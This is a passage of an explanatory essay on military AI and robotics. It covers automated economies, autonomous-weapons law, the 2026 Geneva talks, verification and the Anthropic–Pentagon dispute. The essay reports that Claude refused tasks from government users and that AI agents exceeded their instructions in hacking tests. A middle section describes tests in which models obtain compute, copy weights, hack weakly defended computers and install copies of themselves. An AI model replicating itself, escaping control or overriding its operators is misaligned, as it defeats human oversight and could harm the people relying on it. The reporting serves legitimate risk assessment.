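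Binder expects growth to start slowly because few autonomous robots exist and the machine tools needed to make more are scarce. In his model, electricity generation takes about four years to double, then two years to double again. Cheap oil would run short after the economy had grown severalfold. If the economy then used solar panels, batteries and nuclear power instead of fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years than one. He thinks regulation could delay growth, but that some country would probably allow it because the gains would be so large.

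Robots might not be able to do every job. Binder argues that if people were still needed for one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This argument works well for tasks that many people can learn, but less well for scarce equipment. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. A table of 402 industries can hide a bottleneck like this because it records average purchases by whole industries. A country that automated everything else might still depend on ASML, just as a lunar factory would depend on vitamin parts from Earth.

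The larger uncertainty is whether AI will become capable enough. Binder says current systems aren't close to doing all human cognitive work. He estimates how fast an automated economy might grow, but doesn't predict when one will exist.

If he is right, the military consequences could be enormous even if every robot obeyed orders. A two-year head start would give one state four times its rival's output. Under Lanchester's square law, a force with four times as many equally good drones has sixteen times the strength. With an automated economy, a hostile AI would also no longer need human workers.

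### Programs that copy themselves

Software needs only other computers to copy itself, not mines or factories. An AI program also has to copy its weights, the numbers that determine how it works, which can take up a lot of storage space.

AISI has tested some of the necessary skills with RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks cover how a model might obtain money and computing power, get hold of its own weights, install itself on another computer and keep running there. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares results on 11 of these groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. They were best at simplified versions of the early steps, such as obtaining computing power, and weaker at installing themselves on other computers and continuing to run there.

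A model that is good at each step may still fail at the whole process. If it had a 60% chance of completing each of four independent steps, it would complete all four only 13% of the time, and it would also have to avoid detection. AISI's tests used simplified tasks and, where possible, imitations of outside services such as payment processors. AISI warns that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could copy itself in the real world, or that it would try to without being told.

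Later tests covered more of the process. In May 2026, Palisade Research reported that AI agents had broken into test computers and installed working models on them. The success rate rose from 6% to 81% within a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. But the computers had weak defences, and the researchers told the agents which ones to attack. Models such as Claude and GPT had no access to their own weights, so they installed a different model. In a Palisade simulation, one model produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, but the simulation assumed an unlimited supply of vulnerable computers, much as Drexler's bottle would need an unlimited supply of chemicals.

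In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly objects that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for each new copy would be very easy to notice. Smaller models would attract less attention, and in October 2026 Anthropic warned that they might be only months from spreading between poorly protected household devices. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, the small models could do each step separately but struggled to complete the whole sequence. Larger models completed it in tests that left out some security measures. Anthropic expected such programs to spread slowly but be hard to shut down, because they would have no central off-switch.

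Small models are also the ones that could run on a drone. A program that got past a fleet's security might spread to thousands of drones and take them over, but it couldn't build more drones. For the same reason, AI agents exceeding their instructions in AISI's hacking tests is hardly evidence that robots will start building robots.

### Would an army want a weapon that multiplies without orders?

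A weapon that replaced its own losses would appeal to an army whose supply lines were under attack. It might keep fighting on an island after the enemy had sunk every supply ship, or maintain a minefield without anyone replacing the mines. A state might also hope to deter invasion by threatening to release a weapon the invader couldn't get rid of.

But a robot that carried its own factory would be heavy, slow and complicated, while an ordinary factory can supply thousands of simpler robots from a safe distance. NASA's lunar seed would have made 100 tons of machinery a year, equal in weight to roughly 90,000 one-kilogram drones if those are short tons, or 100,000 if they are metric. Ukraine claims to produce that many drones in less than four days. An enemy who captured a robot able to copy itself would also have the means to make more.

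Robots that copy themselves would also be hard to recall. Suppose an army has a million robots that double in number every year, and an order to stop reaches 99.9% of them. The remaining 1,000 would grow back to about a million in ten years, whereas with ordinary weapons the army would only have 1,000 left to find. To prevent this regrowth, the order would have to reach every robot, or the robots would have to run out of something they needed but couldn't make.

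States have already used software weapons that spread by themselves. Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian equipment for enriching uranium. By September 2010 it had infected about 100,000 computers, many of them outside Iran. Its designers seem to have worried about its spread, because they gave it an expiry date and limited how many computers each infected USB stick could reach. In June 2017 the NotPetya program, which the American and British governments blamed on the Russian military, spread from Ukraine around the world. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. The victims included the Russian state oil company Rosneft.

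These cases show that the risk of losing control doesn't always deter a state, at least when the weapon is cheap and the state can deny responsibility. Physical replicators would be much harder to build and probably easier to trace. An army is far more likely to want an automated factory that expands on command. The army could keep some control by making the factory's chips elsewhere and releasing them in batches, so that the factory would stop growing if deliveries stopped. But the chip plant would be an obvious target for the enemy, which would give the army a reason to let the factory make its own chips.

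## Which rules limit military robots, and which fears do they address?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the laws of war apply to them as they do to other weapons. Armies' main duties, listed in News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), are to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain, and take practical precautions to protect civilians.

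These duties fall on people, who must judge whether an attack is lawful before they launch the weapon. Suppose a commander sends a drone to patrol a road for six hours and attack any truck it finds. Only army trucks are using the road at launch, so the decision seems lawful. In the fourth hour, refugees arrive in trucks and the drone attacks them. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that a weapon is hard to use lawfully if its effects are hard to predict.

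The laws of war also give weak protection against honest mistakes. They forbid deliberate attacks on civilians and require care, but a crew that misreads its equipment, as the *Vincennes* crew did, has usually not committed a war crime.

### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

States that have joined the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check whether international law would forbid a new weapon before they adopt it. The United States hasn't joined, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy. Each state does its own review and doesn't have to publish the result, so outsiders can't tell how strict these reviews are.

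A review of a rifle remains valid as long as the rifle doesn't change, but a drone may get new targeting software every month. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reproduces a Pentagon announcement about weapons that shoot down drones. Under the announced rules, lawyers should generally finish reviewing these weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and the services won't repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Skipping the repeat review is sensible after a cosmetic change such as new paint, but software updates are much harder to classify. A small change to a program can make it mistake a new kind of object for a target, and people may not discover this unless they repeat the tests.

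### The American directive

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the best-known national policy. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. A semi-autonomous drone that loses its radio link must not choose new targets by itself. A drone like the Lupynis, which continues to the target its pilot chose, could meet this requirement. If the reports about the V2U are right, it could not, and the Pentagon would have to put it through the senior review as an autonomous weapon.

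The directive has large exceptions. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when the military needs a weapon urgently. Human-supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks don't need the review, although Patriot missiles, which do much the same job, killed three allied airmen in 2003.

Any defence secretary can rewrite the directive. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and required a new review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision schedule. The update was due in early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon issued it, so the 2023 text may no longer be in force.

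Congress could make some of these rules harder to change. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished on 10 June. The bill would write the directive's review process into law and define what human judgement requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record how it chose its targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a record of failures and near misses, which would help establish the missing accident rate. But in the same bill, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut funding for the office that is supposed to run the tests by two-thirds. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. By 17 November, Congress had passed neither version,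 according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

### Promises without penalties

In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not. Endorsing states promise to review whether their weapons are legal, test them, train the people who use them and build in ways to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration isn't legally binding and has no inspectors.

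The Pentagon's record with its own AI principles suggests how much unenforced promises achieve. In 2021 it adopted six tenets for responsible AI, which stress oversight, verification and monitoring. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, later surveyed officials in charge of 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. But four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The office that teaches the tenets had filled three of its 10 posts. Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage. Still, a declaration between states seems unlikely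 to bind the Pentagon more tightly than its own tenets do.

Governments have made similar promises about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use them. The Senate draft would make this American law by forbidding the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft would not cover AI that picks the targets, but a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid it.

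These promises are worthwhile, but they don't cover false warnings. A president who ordered a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported an attack would still have kept the promise.

### What happened in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 for a conference that was supposed to decide the next step. A group of government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether the rules should be binding.

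UN talks on killer robots ended on 21 November without a binding agreement. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report. Seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on a treaty. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the final text uses "develop" because, according to the conference president, some delegations wouldn't accept even the word "negotiate".

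The compromise gives the experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and to restrict all others.

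Supporters argue mainly that existing law was written for human decisions and doesn't specify which decisions must remain with humans. The UN human rights office doubts that machines can make the complex judgements the law requires, and asks who would be accountable for their mistakes. It also warns that weapons which target people could spread to armed groups and criminals. Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

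Some opponents replied that the laws of war are already sufficient. The United States has long argued that autonomy can make attacks more accurate and so protect civilians, and that a ban could block useful weapons before anyone knows what they can do. Trump's June memorandum adds that America's rivals use these technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". A state that believes this will expect its rivals to ignore a treaty that restrains the countries that comply.

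The claim that existing law is sufficient holds for the worst cases. Russian pilots who hunted civilians around Kherson were already breaking the law, and a new treaty would only have banned the same conduct again. The claim is less convincing for the drone on the six-hour patrol, because existing law doesn't specify how long such a weapon may operate, over how large an area, or whether someone must be able to recall it. A protocol could set those limits.

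The opponents weren't united. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays The Guardian, says diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but thought the Americans were looking for a compromise. It lists European states as supporting or open to a new protocol, yet also names Britain, France and Germany among those that preferred a non-binding deal. China was among the states open to a protocol, but in earlier papers it had proposed banning only weapons that combine several extreme features, including being impossible to stop after launch, which would exempt almost any weapon with an off-switch.

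Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could leave the consensus system. In October, 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. Governments banned cluster munitions outside the convention in 2008. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and Lithuania left it in 2025 because it feared Russia. The states that matter most might also stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, and frightened members might leave it.

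An agreement could also fail to cover much of the AI that armies now use. Decision-support systems, such as those that proposed targets in Gaza and Iran, aren't autonomous weapons when a person approves each attack, even if that takes only 20 seconds.

### Rules of the road for robots

In 2021, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre made a less ambitious proposal, aimed at flash wars. They suggested that states agree on something like the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement for autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles. The United States and the Soviet Union signed that agreement after years of collisions and near misses. Their navies promised not to aim guns or missiles at each other's ships in mock attacks, to signal their intentions and to meet regularly to discuss what had gone wrong.

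Such an agreement might set minimum distances, keep armed robots out of certain waters, and settle what a robot does when something hits it. Greater distance gives people more time to react. Two boats heading towards each other at 30 knots each close a 500-metre gap in 16 seconds and a 5-kilometre gap in nearly three minutes. States could also settle what happens to a captured robot. In December 2016 the Chinese navy picked up an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and returned it five days later, after protests.

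Enforcing these rules would not require inspecting any software, because a navy can see whether the other side's boats keep their distance. But an enemy who knows the rules can exploit them. If a robot boat always retreats when another vessel comes within 500 metres, the crews of a few fishing boats can herd it wherever they like. Neither side has much reason to obey the rules once a war has begun.

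### How could anyone check?

A limit on autonomy is much harder to check than a limit on missiles. People can count silos in satellite images and warheads during inspections, but a drone like the Altius, which can also act alone, could stop waiting for human approval without looking any different.

Inspectors could examine the software instead. Suppose an army has 10,000 drones and has secretly loaded forbidden software onto 1% of them. If inspectors checked 300 at random, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one with the forbidden software. But the army could load the software after the inspectors left. It would also be reluctant to allow inspections, since anyone who has studied a drone's software may know how to fool the drone.

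Tamper-resistant logs in every weapon, recording who approved each attack, would help more because investigators could examine them after a suspicious strike. The Senate draft would require similar logs, but for American use. Investigators could see a foreign government's logs only if it handed them over, and most attack drones destroy themselves along with any record they haven't transmitted.

Bans without inspections have a mixed history. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly built a huge programme to make them. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers seems to have held, perhaps because armies had little need for such lasers. A ban on autonomous weapons would be more like the biological weapons treaty, because jamming can cut the link between a weapon and its remote operator, which gives armies a strong reason to cheat.

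### Can a supplier set limits?

If states won't bind themselves, the companies that make AI might refuse to supply it for some purposes, as Anthropic tried to do. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI company to put models on classified government networks. It ruled out using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded "all lawful use". When talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026, and the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days.

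The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the law, not a company, should decide how the armed forces fight. It also says it must be able to rely on its tools. Anthropic had trained some restrictions into Claude, which had refused tasks from government users, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Reliability is a real safety concern, because people can also die when a defence fails to fire, as they did when the Patriot battery at Dhahran failed to intercept a Scud.

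Anthropic argued that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance was incompatible with democracy. It also said the government had unlawfully retaliated against it. Anthropic had stated its limits openly, while the law on supply-chain risks seems aimed at hidden sabotage, such as a foreign spy concealing a flaw in a computer chip.

Courts have split over the two designations. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside one, ruling that the law behind it covers sabotage by an adversary, not a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. That law covers "any person" who manipulates a product, and the majority held that training restrictions into a model counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that contractors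 would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat, as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports.

A supplier can still refuse to sell, but the appeals ruling lets the government exclude it from other contractors' military work as well, which makes refusal expensive. The June memorandum also requires agencies to buy models from several suppliers and, with some exceptions, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy. One company's refusal will matter little if a competitor accepts the terms.

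Strong suppliers would not be entirely reassuring either, because a company that can make an army's AI refuse some orders might also be able to make it obey the company. Forethought's hypothetical coup begins this way.

### Dominance and power at home

Most of these rules concern the moment when a machine attacks someone, so they are most relevant to accidents.

| Rule | Legal force in late 2026 | Fear it mainly addresses |
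|---|---|---|
| Laws of war | Binding | Unlawful killing of civilians, including massacres in war |
| Legal review of weapons | Binding on many states | Accidents, if updates bring a new review |
| US directive | Binding inside the US military, but easy to rewrite | Accidents and loss of control |
| Political Declaration | None | Accidents and loss of control |
| Nuclear promises | Mostly none | A launch without a human decision |
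| Geneva instrument | Undecided, not yet drafted | Accidents and possibly massacres |
| Incidents agreement | Only proposed | Flash war |
| Suppliers' limits | Depends on the contract and the courts | Autonomous attacks and surveillance at home |

None of the rules in the table limits how strong a state may become, so a country could obey them all and still have enough robots to defeat all its neighbours. Earlier treaties did try to limit strength. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fixed the battleship tonnage of Britain, the United States and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, and compliance could be checked because battleships are hard to hide for long. Nobody is negotiating such a ratio for drones or military AI, and in its memorandum the White House promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries", which is close to a definition of dominance. The rules also don't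 restore the pressure at home that governments face when they send soldiers to war, so a rich state could fight more often while obeying all of them.

Seizure of power at home is almost as neglected. The convention behind the Geneva talks covers wars between states and civil wars, but not riots and other internal disturbances. A protocol that only banned using certain weapons in war might therefore not apply to robots surrounding a parliament, whereas a ban on possessing them would, because a ruler can't turn a weapon on citizens without having it. Whether a treaty bans possession or only use matters a lot for this fear, but the public debate in Geneva was mostly about whether the rules should be legally binding.

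The June memorandum requires the new directive to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". This could help against a rebellious general or a scheming supplier, but would do little against a president, who is at the top of the chain. The memorandum defines the chain as serving "a lawful objective", but doesn't specify who decides what is lawful when the president and Congress disagree. If the appeals court's reasoning stands, a company that trained its model without the Pentagon's consent to refuse orders in such a dispute might risk exclusion.

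American law limits the use of soldiers as police, but the Insurrection Act lets a president deploy them in an emergency. The Department of Homeland Security, a civilian agency, forbids improper large-scale monitoring of people with AI, but its chief AI officer can waive this ban or any other requirement in its AI policy, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that a waiver needs no independent review, notice to Congress or end date.
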